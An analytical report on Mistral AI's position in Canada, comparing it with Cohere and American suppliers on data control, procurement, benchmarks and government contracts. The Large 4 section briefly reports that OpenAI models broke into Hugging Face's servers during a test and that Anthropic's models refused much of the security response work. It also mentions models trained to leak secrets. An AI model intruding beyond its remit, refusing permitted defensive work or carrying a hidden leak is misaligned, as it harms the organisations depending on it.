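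According to Reuters, Azure customers will also be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, which would give regulated industries an alternative to infrastructure under American control. Whether the service is actually outside American control depends on how the companies divide the work. If Mistral owns the building but Microsoft operates the service and can copy customers' files, an American court could still order Microsoft to copy them.

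The Microsoft deal probably makes Mistral a more stable supplier by bringing in money and customers, but it also gives the American company more influence over Mistral. The two plan to look for customers together, and if Microsoft came to provide a large part of Mistral's cloud revenue, it might get priority when processors were scarce. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, notes that Microsoft presented the arrangement as one option among several rather than its standard answer on sovereignty, and Canadian customers could sensibly treat it as one option too.

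A minority investor in Mistral can't normally switch off a customer's service or read the customer's data. Ownership would matter much more if an American company bought Mistral outright. Customers who had downloaded the weights would keep their current models, but cloud customers would have an American supplier.

### Three replies to the objection

#### Nobody can take back the weights

Mistral cannot physically take back a model that a customer already has. A customer could lose its legal right to use the model by breaking the licence, but Mistral would have to go to court to stop it. The main weakness is that the customer has no right to the next model.

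How much an older model matters depends on the job. The benefits assistant looks up its rules in a manual that the ministry updates itself, so a model from 2026 might still do the job well in 2030. A bank's security team would need a newer model much sooner, because attackers will use the newest models they can get. A defender whose model is two years older than theirs may be worse off than one whose service is occasionally interrupted.

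If Mistral stopped publishing weights, the ministry could switch to another developer's open model. It could keep its manual, its test questions and most of its software, but it would have to repeat the testing and any fine-tuning. For a buyer that wants to benefit from open weights in the long run, a supply of open models from several countries therefore matters more than whether Mistral keeps publishing its own.

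#### Several suppliers are safer than one

Carney took this view two days after the shutdown. He said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but Canada would be doing something wrong if it didn't "build out and diversify" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). Carney, who used to run two central banks, compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

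The comparison is useful because the banks in 2008 were less independent than they had looked. Suppose each of two AI suppliers has a 2% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. But if a quarter of each supplier's risk comes from something they share, such as the same cloud company, the chance of losing both is about 0.5%. That is 13 times as high, though still much lower than the 2% risk with one supplier. A customer that runs both an American model and a Mistral model on Azure therefore gets less protection than two independent suppliers would provide.

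A backup is also useful only if staff know how to switch to it. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) suggests making continuity tests and rights to end a contract part of ordinary AI management. An agency might run its call centre on the backup model for one day every three months and compare its error rate with the main model's. This takes staff time, but it can reveal problems that are hard to find otherwise, such as a connector that fails or a backup model that misreads French dates.

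Adding a second supplier makes a service more reliable but can make data less private, because two companies may hold the files and two sets of courts may be able to demand them. The banking comparison leaves out this drawback. An agency can avoid it by running the backup model on its own hardware, and a small Mistral model would suit that use well.

#### An ally may be enough

Canada isn't trying to make everything itself. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney presented the strategy as a plan for sovereign AI "for Canada, and for our allies". Evan Solomon, the AI minister, says that "sovereignty is not solitude". He told Koetsier, in *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*, that only the United States, China, France and Canada have a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that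 others can build on. His list omits several countries that also have one, including South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But a Canadian buyer who accepts the list and wants a foreign supplier that is neither American nor Chinese has only Mistral to choose from.

Cost is a good reason to rely on allies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing. With that budget, Canada can't build everything itself and still have money to help hospitals and small businesses use AI.

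The United States is also Canada's ally, but its June order made no exception for Canadians. The lawyer Appleton (2026) wrote in *The Off Switch* the next day that Canada "was not in the room". France could do something similar. EU export law lets a member country require a licence for technology that isn't on the normal control list if public security is at stake. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a powerful model from the European market. Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could help attackers. If a later version were much more dangerous, France might well stop its release, and some Canadians would agree with that decision.

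Still, France seems less likely than the United States to cut off Canadian customers in the next few years. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, responded to the shutdown in *Dependence Day* by calling for "open European digital autonomy", and France would look foolish if it then did to Canada what it had just complained about. That is a reasonable political judgement, but an election in either country could change it. Mistral's cloud is therefore useful as a second supplier, but not safe as the only supplier for an essential service.

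### The American companies' answer

American companies deny that they are controlled by their government or secretly passing it data. They also sell their own versions of sovereign AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Hemmadi in 2025 that sovereignty means giving countries control over their citizens' data and letting them adapt AI to their languages and cultures. OpenAI had started a programme that May to customise ChatGPT for individual countries and help them expand their computing capacity.

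This addresses some customers' concerns. A Quebec school board that mainly wants good French and local storage may get both from OpenAI, along with a better model. But Lehane's definition leaves out who can shut off access, which was the problem in June. A local data centre wouldn't have helped a Canadian user of Fable 5, because the order was based on the user's nationality, not the location of the computers.

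An American model gives a Canadian organisation the same physical control as a French one if the organisation can download the weights. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and an organisation that downloaded them can run them on a machine disconnected from the internet and keep using them whatever the US government does. For an organisation willing to run its own hardware, whether a model is open therefore matters more than whether it is French or American. Mistral's nationality matters most to customers who use its cloud or expect to need its next model.

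The scores below assume an open Mistral model. In the last column, the Canadian customer owns the machines and Mistral's staff have no remote access. "Weak" means the supplier or a foreign government can decide without the customer's agreement. "Partial" means the customer could keep the same model by moving it elsewhere. "Strong" means the customer decides.

| Control over | US closed model through its maker's service | Mistral's cloud | Mistral weights on Canadian hardware |
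|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Weak: the maker can read the text, and US courts can demand it even if it is stored in Canada | Weak: Mistral can read the text, and French, EU and possibly US authorities can demand it | Strong: Mistral has nothing to hand over, though courts can still go to the customer |
| Model | Weak: the maker can change or restrict it at any time | Partial: Mistral changes the hosted version, but the customer can download the old one | Strong: the customer can freeze or alter it, but can't see the training data |
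| Computers | Weak: the maker or its cloud company decides who gets capacity | Weak: Mistral decides, and Microsoft is now a large customer for the same capacity | Strong for machines already bought, weak for replacements, which need American chips |
| Off switch | Weak: the US government used it in June 2026 | Partial: Mistral or France can stop the service, but not the use of downloaded weights | Strong for the current model, weak for future ones |

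## How does Mistral compare with Cohere and the American companies in Canada?

A Canadian buyer that wants an alternative to American AI will probably think of Cohere before Mistral. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. It focuses more on businesses and governments than on consumers, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Its main product, North, is a system for building AI agents. Like Mistral, Cohere trains its own models, adapts them to each customer, advertises their ability in French, and can install everything on the customer's machines, where Cohere can't see the data.

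The companies' offers are so similar that a buyer has to compare them on other things, such as their existing customers, what the licence allows, and who owns the computers. The Canadian government has also been buying part of Cohere since October 2026, which is awkward.

### Customers and licences

Cohere is far ahead in Canada. Its customers include the banks RBC and TD and the telecom company Bell, while Mistral has a non-binding agreement with Quebec and some clients it hasn't named. The worldwide comparison is less clear. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere's customer count grew 20-fold in a year, to 300, and that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165%. That implies only about 15 customers a year earlier, so Cohere probably doesn't count everyone who uses its models. Mistral's count of more than 125 covers only large companies.

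Gomez said in October that Cohere was now the "largest AI company outside the United States and China" (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Whether that is true depends on how size is measured. Cohere's valuation of C$35.7 billion assumes that it raises all the money it is seeking. Bloomberg put the company at US$20.5 billion without the new money. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September, and it had more than twice as many employees in May 2026 as Cohere had in August 2025.

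The bigger difference for a buyer is the licence. Anyone can download Large 4, and a bank can run it for its own staff without asking Mistral. Cohere has also published weights, including Command R+ in 2024 and Command A in 2025, but under a licence that allows free research use and requires a separate agreement for commercial use, including by a bank.

With such a contract, the bank can still run the model on its own servers, so its data gets much the same protection. The contract's wording determines what happens when it ends. A careful customer could negotiate the right to keep using the installed version forever, and could enforce it in a Canadian court. But the customer couldn't hire another company to host the model unless Cohere agreed.

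Mistral and Cohere have similar views on who should decide how a model behaves. Cohere's Nick Frosst wants models to follow the deployer's written instructions and doesn't think developers should build their own norms into training. *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) gives his example of a security agency that needs hacking features a private company would block. Mistral similarly complains about closed models that refuse security work, and both positions leave the customer responsible for misuse.

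### Whose computers?

Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, while Cohere rents its computing capacity. In March 2025, the federal government finalized up to C$240 million for a C$725 million project to give Cohere computing capacity in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). The capacity was to come from a new data centre belonging to CoreWeave, an American cloud company, according to The Logic's *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*. ISED's *Strategic Response Fund*, a federal statement on Cohere's expansion, confirms that Cohere doesn't operate the data centres it uses.

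A Canadian model in a Canadian building may therefore run on machines that an American company controls, which brings back the legal exposure described earlier. This matters more if Cohere uses the data centre to answer customers' questions as well as to train models, because CoreWeave might then hold customers' files. If Cohere only trains models there, CoreWeave never holds those files.

Cohere has been looking for Canadian partners. On 19 June 2026, a week after Washington cut off Anthropic's top models, Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reported that four Canadian companies were teaming up to build sovereign AI infrastructure in the country. A data centre that Bell owned and operated would remove the reliance on an American data centre owner, but it would almost certainly still need American-designed processors. Canada has been losing companies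 that might have supplied Canadian ones. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, names the AI chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent as examples of firms Ottawa doesn't want to leave or sell to foreign buyers.

None of this matters much for customers with their own hardware. A customer that wants a hosted service with its data in Canada is more likely to get one from Cohere, because Mistral's own data centres are in Europe.

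| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Named Canadian customers | Quebec government (non-binding agreement) | RBC, TD, Bell and others |
| Staff | 1,000 (May 2026) | 450 (August 2025) |
| Valuation | €21 billion (September 2026) | C$35.7 billion if its funding round fills (October 2026) |
| Best-known models | Large 4: free to download, with limits on selling access | Command R+ and Command A: free to download, but not for commercial use |
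| Computers | Owns data centres in Europe | Rents capacity, some of it in Canada |
| Government backing | France, as a customer and promoter | Canada, as a funder, user and shareholder |

### Ottawa's stake in Cohere

Carney announced the investment on 29 October 2026 at Mila in Montreal, on the first day of a summit with the European Union. Ottawa will buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares, in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere has to do:

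- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada
- put money into Canadian research partnerships and make room for students and new graduates
- continue cooperating with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Ottawa's investment is part of a round in which Cohere hopes to raise C$7 billion. The German retailer Schwarz Group is leading the round, and Nvidia and Bell's venture arm are also investing. Ottawa hasn't disclosed how much of the company it will own. If it pays the full C$1.6 billion for ordinary shares at the announced valuation, it would own about 4.5%, but special terms could change what that stake is worth and how much influence it gives Ottawa.

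The government gave several reasons. Carney wants businesses and governments to control where their sensitive data is stored and who can see it, and he thinks they need a large Canadian supplier for this. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wants to show founders that they can build a global company without leaving. Taxpayers will also share in any profit.

The promise about the headquarters responds to a real worry. In April, Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and said the combined firm would be "anchored in" Canada and Germany (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). Joëlle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, had already promised that the company would always have its headquarters in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere will ‘always’ remain headquartered in Canada, Pineau says*). Yet six weeks after her promise, a joint release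 by Mila (2026) and Cohere described the company as "headquartered in Toronto and San Francisco". A headquarters in San Francisco may put Cohere within reach of American courts, so a buyer that prefers Cohere to avoid them should probably consult its lawyers first.

#### The criticism

Conservative MPs asked why Cohere needed public money when it was attracting billions in private money. Adam Chambers said good terms should have drawn enough private investors. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked what would happen if somebody bought Cohere or it broke its commitments. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms.

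A reasonable answer to Chambers is that Ottawa may be paying for commitments to Canadian jobs and a Canadian headquarters, which private investors had little reason to insist on. If so, the secrecy is a bigger problem, because the value of those commitments depends on what happens if Cohere breaks them. Paying in stages lets Ottawa withhold money if that happens, but only until it makes the last payment.

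Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, calls the federal investment in Cohere probably the largest ever federal equity investment in one private technology company, and three times the size of a federal growth fund with a similar purpose. The government may make similar investments in other companies. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, called Cohere the "poster child" for this kind of investment and expects the state to do more to create national champions, according to Nichols (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*.

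#### The questions to Patrick Pichette

In September 2026, Carney chose Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is supposed to modernize public services, speed up the use of AI in government, and use Ottawa's purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies. Pichette had been on Cohere's board since 2025 and a partner at Inovia Capital, one of Cohere's investors. CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026) reported that he accepted a salary of $1 a year.

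MPs questioned Pichette about these ties on 19 November. He said he had left Cohere's board when he took the job and hadn't been in contact with the company since. He had also resigned from Inovia but still owned shares in it, which he would put in a blind trust in the coming weeks. He acknowledged he had known during the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment. The agency's new chief operating officer will make any decisions involving Cohere.

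*MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Pichette told the committee he had no idea whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere. He could easily have found out, because the October funding announcement named Inovia as an investor. Conservative MP Dan Mazier also asked Pichette about having urged the government a year earlier to declare Cohere a national champion.

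None of this shows that Pichette did anything improper, and people with his experience usually have investments. The harder problem is the scope of his recusal. If a department wants to hire Mistral for work that Cohere could also do, the decision affects Cohere as much as a contract with Cohere would, but a recusal limited to files that name Cohere would not cover it. The chief operating officer also presumably reports to Pichette, which limits how independent those decisions can look.

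### Can Mistral still win federal work?

Ottawa owns 4.5% of Cohere, which gives it a financial interest in the company's success. The size of that interest depends on whether it is measured by Cohere's profit or by its value. Suppose a department is choosing between Mistral and Cohere for a contract worth C$10 million a year, on which Cohere would make C$2 million in profit. Ottawa's share of the profit would be C$90,000, too little to influence anybody. But investors often value fast-growing companies at a large multiple of their revenue. At 30 times revenue, the contract would add C$300 million to Cohere's value and C$13.5 million to the value of Ottawa's stake, more than the department would pay in a year.

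Officials who evaluate bids are unlikely to make this calculation. The political pressure is probably stronger, because ministers who have put C$1.6 billion into Cohere would be embarrassed if their departments chose its competitor. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, pointed out that Ottawa is becoming the owner, funder, customer and regulator of the same companies. The government that writes Canada's AI rules will therefore also own part of Mistral's closest rival.

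Ottawa favoured Cohere even before buying shares in it, and signed a non-binding agreement with the company in 2025. Mark Schaan, a senior federal official, told MPs that such agreements were a "signalling mechanism" to show other departments a company's strategic value, and that procurement was a separate step, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His answer, which a Conservative MP called "great government-speak", was fairly clear and not encouraging for a company without an agreement.

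The work has been modest where details are public. The federal innovation department built a tool that summarizes parliamentary committee meetings, partly with a Cohere model. The tool would save an estimated 520 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one employee's time, according to an internal memo that The Logic obtained.

#### The national strategy

The government published its AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The strategy's six pillars include technological sovereignty, international alliances and the growth of Canadian champions. Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy highlights Cohere, along with LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The strategy also confirmed that Ottawa intended to take stakes in promising AI firms.

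The part about alliances gives Mistral some support, since France is a friendly country and Ottawa wants closer ties with Europe. But Cohere fits that part too. It is merging with a German company, a German retailer leads its funding round, and Carney announced the federal stake in front of European leaders. By investing in Cohere, Ottawa can support both its national champion and its alliances without buying anything from Mistral.

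Cohere's Frosst compares sovereign AI to Canada's nuclear industry, where plants operate under domestic oversight but use some imported parts. By that standard, sovereign AI doesn't require Canadian ownership, and a federal department that ran Mistral's weights on its own servers would have it too.

#### Procurement rules

Federal purchasing rules favour Canadian companies, but within limits. Ottawa's Buy Canadian policy, which took effect in December 2025, gives preference to Canadian suppliers and content in large purchases. However, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union generally requires federal departments to treat European bidders like domestic ones when a contract is above a certain value. Canada can make exceptions for national security, which are easy to argue for when AI handles sensitive files. Most pilot projects begin as smaller contracts, which the agreement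 does not cover.

Mistral's Montreal office might help it win a tender, depending on how the tender defines a Canadian supplier. Its best federal opportunities are probably jobs where a department wants a model it can keep using without a contract, or a second supplier in case the first fails. Provinces, cities and private companies don't own shares in Cohere through the federal deal, so Mistral should find it easier to sell to them.

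### Large 4 against the best models

The American companies' main advantage is better models. Mistral published results for a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and for the finished model on 29 October. Nolan (2026) reported the later results in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

| Test | Who ran it, and when | Large 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks in a computer's command line | Artificial Analysis, for the 6 October preview | 28.3% | |
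| The same test | Mistral's figures, 29 October | 41% | GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open): about the same; Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, closed): 60.9% |
| Coding Agent Index: average of three programming tests | Artificial Analysis, for the preview | 49.8% | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max (both Chinese): lower |
| Blind rating of code by professionals, out of 5 | Mistral with the data company Surge AI, for the preview | 3.74 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, closed): 4.22; GLM-5.3: 3.60; Kimi K3 (Chinese, open): 3.59 |
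| Cyber Index: finding and fixing security flaws | Artificial Analysis, for the preview | Among the top five worldwide | |
| Cybench: 40 exercises from security competitions | Published by Mistral, for the preview | 93% | |

Artificial Analysis is an independent benchmarking firm, so its results deserve more weight than Mistral's own. The jump from 28.3% to 41% is large for three weeks' work. That gain alone would have raised Large 4's average on the Coding Agent Index to about 54% if its scores on the other two tests had stayed the same. Mistral says the finished model narrowly leads all other open models on that index.

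Large 4 was less impressive as a general model. Artificial Analysis rated the preview about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but found that it cost over four times as much per task as comparable open models. Mistral says the finished version uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. That should reduce the cost, though GLM-5.3 may not be one of the cheaper models in Artificial Analysis's comparison. All these results date from October, and the American companies have released newer models since.

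#### When the gap matters

The gap matters most when a model has to complete many steps in a row without help. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps correctly to move a bank's old software to a new system. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes in 82% of attempts. At 97% per step, it finishes in only 54%. A bank that wants agents to write software overnight therefore has good reason to pay for the best closed model.

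The gap matters much less when tasks are short and someone checks the results. How well an assistant finds a rule in a manual, pulls names from a registry document or drafts a routine letter depends heavily on the search, the instructions and the quality of the documents.

Finding a subtle flaw in a large program takes the most capable model available, but even that model is no use for security work if it refuses the job. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

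This is good evidence for open models but weaker evidence for Mistral, since the team chose a Chinese one. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, argues that companies shouldn't trust Chinese models because future export controls could apply to them and because somebody could train a model to leak a company's secrets. Export controls wouldn't affect weights a customer has already downloaded, as Stock says about Mistral's models. Training a model to leak secrets is a real risk, but it is hard to check for in any model, including a French one. Running the model on a machine with no outside connection largely prevents leaks, whichever country the model comes from. Many Canadian banks and ministries will still reject a Chinese model for political reasons, and for them Mistral's lead over other Western open models matters a lot.

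### Who speaks Quebec French?

In 2025, Mensch described to Hemmadi the idea of adapting Mistral's models to Quebec French with local help. The idea is plausible because Mistral had already worked with Singapore's defence ministry on a model trained on the country's laws and culture. Mistral says Large 4's training data covers more than 160 languages, but that figure doesn't show how much of the French came from Quebec.

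The differences can cause practical mistakes. In France, *le dîner* is the evening meal, while in Quebec it usually means lunch. A Quebec parent who asks a benefits agency to call *après le dîner* wants a call in the early afternoon, but a model trained mostly on texts from France might schedule it for nine at night. Institutions also differ: a *collège* in France teaches children from about 11 to 15, while a *cégep* in Quebec is a kind of college that students attend between secondary school and university.

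Formal written French is otherwise similar in both places. A model can get most local terms and institutions from the agency's own documents through retrieval, without extra training. Speech is harder, because a system that transcribes calls has to handle accents from Montreal, the Saguenay and the Gaspé. Mensch named audio as one of Mistral's strengths, so adaptation may help most with speech.

A buyer could compare how well a model handles Parisian and Quebec French by writing 300 questions twice, once as a Parisian would ask them and once as a Quebecer would. If the model answers 94% of the first set correctly and 88% of the second, the six-point difference comes from the language, since the facts are the same. Fine-tuning should then narrow the difference. Quebec readers should also rate the tone, because a model that imitates informal speech in an official letter could sound insulting.

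Cohere plans to research this kind of measurement with Mila, but the May 2026 announcement contained no results and was vague about methods. A public test would also be useful to Mistral. Ideally, neither company would see the questions in advance, because either could train its model on similar ones and get a score that overstated its ability.

Quebec French is unlikely to give Mistral a lasting advantage, because Cohere has the local research partner and American models also write French. A Quebec university could even adapt an open-weight Mistral model without Mistral's help.

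There is also little public evidence about which company has the better model. The comparisons Mistral published for Large 4 in October included American and Chinese competitors but not Cohere. No published test seems to compare the two companies' current models on Canadian work in English or French, so buyers will have to run their own.

### Is there room for both?

Mensch told Hemmadi that Canadian customers might use models from both Mistral and Cohere, and that Mistral goes "much more for the technical use cases", such as audio, images and reasoning. This was a fair distinction in September 2025, when Cohere was best known for searching and summarizing business documents.

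It has become less convincing since. In October 2026, Cohere bought Aisle, a Czech startup that uses AI for cybersecurity (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The purchase takes Cohere into the field where Mistral advertises Large 4 most heavily. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha also gives it a base in Mistral's home market, so the two companies' businesses increasingly overlap in both Europe and North America.

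The largest Canadian customers may also be hard for Mistral to win. TD announced a C$25 million collaboration with Cohere in September 2026, and RBC was using a customized version of Cohere's North by August 2025, according to The Logic. A bank that has spent a year connecting Cohere's system to its own systems would need a strong reason to pay Mistral's engineers to repeat that work.

Still, most Canadian organisations haven't made such a choice yet, and the market is growing fast enough for both companies to find new customers. For many of those buyers, the main alternative will be an American product that comes with software they already use, so Mistral and Cohere both benefit if more of them decide that control is worth some extra trouble. But a customer that uses both companies, as Mensch suggests, may bring the second one little revenue. A bank with Cohere as its main supplier could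 download Large 4 as a backup for its own staff and pay Mistral nothing.

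## Do Mistral's government agreements turn into paid work?

Mistral's best-documented agreements with other governments have mostly led to work, in two cases within about nine months. It is much harder to establish what the governments paid. A contract sets a price or the terms for future orders, while a deployment means that civil servants or soldiers use the system. A trial may give thousands of employees a chatbot before the government has decided to buy it, and a signed contract may lead to few orders.

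### Luxembourg, France and Singapore

Luxembourg signed a strategic partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025, and Mistral promised to open offices there and create skilled jobs. As part of the partnership, the defence minister signed a contract to bring Mistral's tools into the armed forces' work, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). Everything Mistral supplied was to run on site, under the state's control. In March 2026, the Government of Luxembourg (2026) announced that Mistral's tools had been installed on site and that all civil servants would get a chatbot for sensitive information within weeks.

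Luxembourg therefore has both a contract and a deployment, but there is little information about results. Mistral's customer page of 24 April, *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026), restates the agreement without giving the number of users or naming any task that became faster. Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026) reports that Luxembourg also put €10 million into Mistral's latest funding round in September. That buys about 0.05% of the company, which is too little for much influence but gives Luxembourg a small financial interest in Mistral's success.

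The French armed forces went from a cooperation pact with Mistral in March 2025 to a three-year contract, which Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) dates to that December. The contract is a framework agreement, which sets the terms for the forces to order Mistral's models, software and services as needed. Several related bodies can also order, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026). Mistral will install its models on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune them on defence data. The ministry disclosed no specific uses, which is normal for defence, so the extent of daily use is uncertain.

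The French civil service started with a trial. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants, with the goal of eventually reaching all 5.7 million. In November 2025, however, the finance ministry agreed to contribute only up to €129,849.19 to a test lasting until June 2026, according to the Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*. At the $25 a month Mistral charges per user on its standard team plan, this would pay for about 1,000 people for six months. Other ministries may also have contributed.

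The test ran Mistral's proprietary models on a secure French cloud, so the government had a French supplier and host but didn't get to keep the model weights. One stated purpose was to guide purchases from mid-2026. That June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu pledged €655 million for AI, including one sovereign chatbot for about a million state employees, according to *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chatbot looks like the kind of purchase the test was meant to guide, but the pledge covers much more than that and isn't a contract with Mistral.

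Singapore's defence ministry approached Mistral first. Geoff Soon, who runs Mistral's sales in the region, told Ang that the ministry's email went to the spam folder in 2024, when Mistral had 20 employees, and that somebody had to phone about it. The work on a model adapted to Singapore followed. In November 2025, Mistral signed a memorandum of understanding with HTX, the home affairs ministry's science and technology agency, to deepen their work on video, robotics and cybersecurity. HTX was also an early partner for Mistral's custom-training product, Forge, according to VentureBeat (2026). The memorandum therefore extended an existing relationship, while Quebec's agreement is supposed to start one.

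| Government | First step | What followed | Money reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Partnership, June 2025 | Defence contract at once; on-site installation by March 2026 | None for the work | Contract and deployment |
| French armed forces | Cooperation pact, March 2025 | Three-year framework agreement, December 2025 | None | Contract, extent of use undisclosed |
| French civil service | Partnership to equip 10,000 people | Trial to June 2026, then a spending pledge | Up to €129,849 from the finance ministry | Trial; a later contract is not established |
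| Singapore | Approach from the defence ministry, 2024 | Adapted model, memorandum with HTX, regional headquarters | None | Continuing work, contract terms undisclosed |
| Quebec | Non-binding agreement, June 2026 | Talks about applications | None | Neither by early December 2026 |

Mistral also lists Morocco, Greece and Slovakia as governments it works with, and says it is building models that understand Moroccan Arabic and Amazigh. Less information is available about these cases. In August 2026, Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, "in the hundreds of millions of Euros", though later commercial agreements could change the outcome. Mistral did not specify who pays whom, and it is exploring the use of HUMAIN's data centres, so some of the money could flow from Mistral to Saudi Arabia.

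### The Caisse des Dépôts contract

The best public financial information comes from Caisse des Dépôts, a French state-owned financial group that includes the postal service and the insurer CNP. On 4 May 2026, Caisse des Dépôts (2026) announced that 19 of its entities would use Mistral's services, starting with nearly 40,000 licences and possibly growing to 100,000 users. The contract is capped at €140 million.

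BOAMP's official award notice, *Avis d’attribution de marché* (2026), shows that the contract went to Computacenter and Sopra Steria, two large IT companies, rather than to Mistral. They supply Mistral's products as part of what Sopra Steria (2026) calls a comprehensive catalogue of AI services. Up to €80 million is for those services and for experts, and up to €60 million is for computing capacity. The purchasing group has no minimum spend and estimated the contract at €70 million, half the €140 million ceiling. The contract runs for two years, with two possible one-year extensions.

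Mistral's share is not public, but its list price allows a rough estimate. At $25 per user per month, 40,000 licences cost $12 million a year, or about €10 million. Over four years that is €41 million, around half the ceiling for AI services. For 100,000 users, the same price would total about €103 million, which is above the ceiling, so the group must expect a discount, slow growth in users, or both. Mistral could plausibly earn tens of millions of euros over the life of the contract, but it could also earn much less.

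This is still more than outsiders know about most of Mistral's deals. In late May 2026, Mistral presented partnerships with BMW, Airbus and the electricity company EDF without giving a detailed amount for any of them. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) criticized this and identified the Caisse des Dépôts deal as the main French contract for Mistral's products that has a public price. The criticism is fair, although private companies seldom publish what they pay for software, and Mistral's competitors also announce partnerships without prices. The missing amounts matter more when the customer is a government, because taxpayers are paying and other governments could use the figures to negotiate.

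Some of Mistral's customers are also its investors. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, uses Mistral's models and was its largest shareholder in May. BNP Paribas is a customer, a shareholder and one of the banks that lent Mistral money for data centres. Bpifrance, a public investment bank, is also a shareholder and one of those lenders, and it is a customer through the purchasing group led by Caisse des Dépôts. Companies often invest in suppliers they like, so these ties don't show that the purchases are artificial, but some customers may be buying partly to help Mistral grow. Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, says that supporting French technology companies, partly through public orders, has become a necessary mission, but Quebec has no such reason to buy from a French company.

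### Is Quebec on the same path?

The other public customers had usually settled some practical matters before large orders became likely. Luxembourg had decided where the models would run and had one ministry under contract from the start. France's civil service trial had a model, a host, at least part of a budget, and a date by which the results should guide purchases. The French armed forces had AMIAD, a specialized defence AI agency, to manage the work. Caisse des Dépôts held a public tender for the AI services and received eight bids.

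Quebec has officials responsible for AI and, if Janiewicz is right, a short list of uses. But it hasn't publicly named a use, a host, a budget or an agency to run the first trial. A small paid pilot with an end date would be the most informative next sign of whether Quebec will buy anything, much more so than another memorandum or ministerial visit.

Mistral's planned offices in Montreal and Toronto are also weak evidence that paid government work is coming. Mistral was already working with BMW and Siemens Energy when it opened a hub in Munich on 28 September 2026, according to its *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026). The hub combines researchers in industrial AI with engineers who serve customers, much like the plan for Canada. In Singapore, the regional headquarters came about two years after the first government work, and engineers and scientists make up over 70% of the staff. Mistral seems to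 expand where it has customers or expects them soon. The customers behind the Canadian expansion could easily be banks or energy companies, with the Quebec government as a useful introduction to them.

It is too early to call the Quebec agreement a failure. In Luxembourg and the French armed forces, about nine months passed between the first agreement and the installation or contract. At that pace, Quebec's June 2026 agreement would produce a result in March 2027. Quebec has since changed its government and dismantled its digital ministry, so a delay until summer 2027 would be unsurprising.

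The French cases are probably too optimistic as a guide, because the French state wants Mistral to succeed for industrial and political reasons. Luxembourg and Singapore are better comparisons, since Mistral was a foreign supplier in both. But governments and companies like to publicize agreements that go well and rarely announce when one lapses, so Mistral's true success rate is likely lower than these examples suggest.

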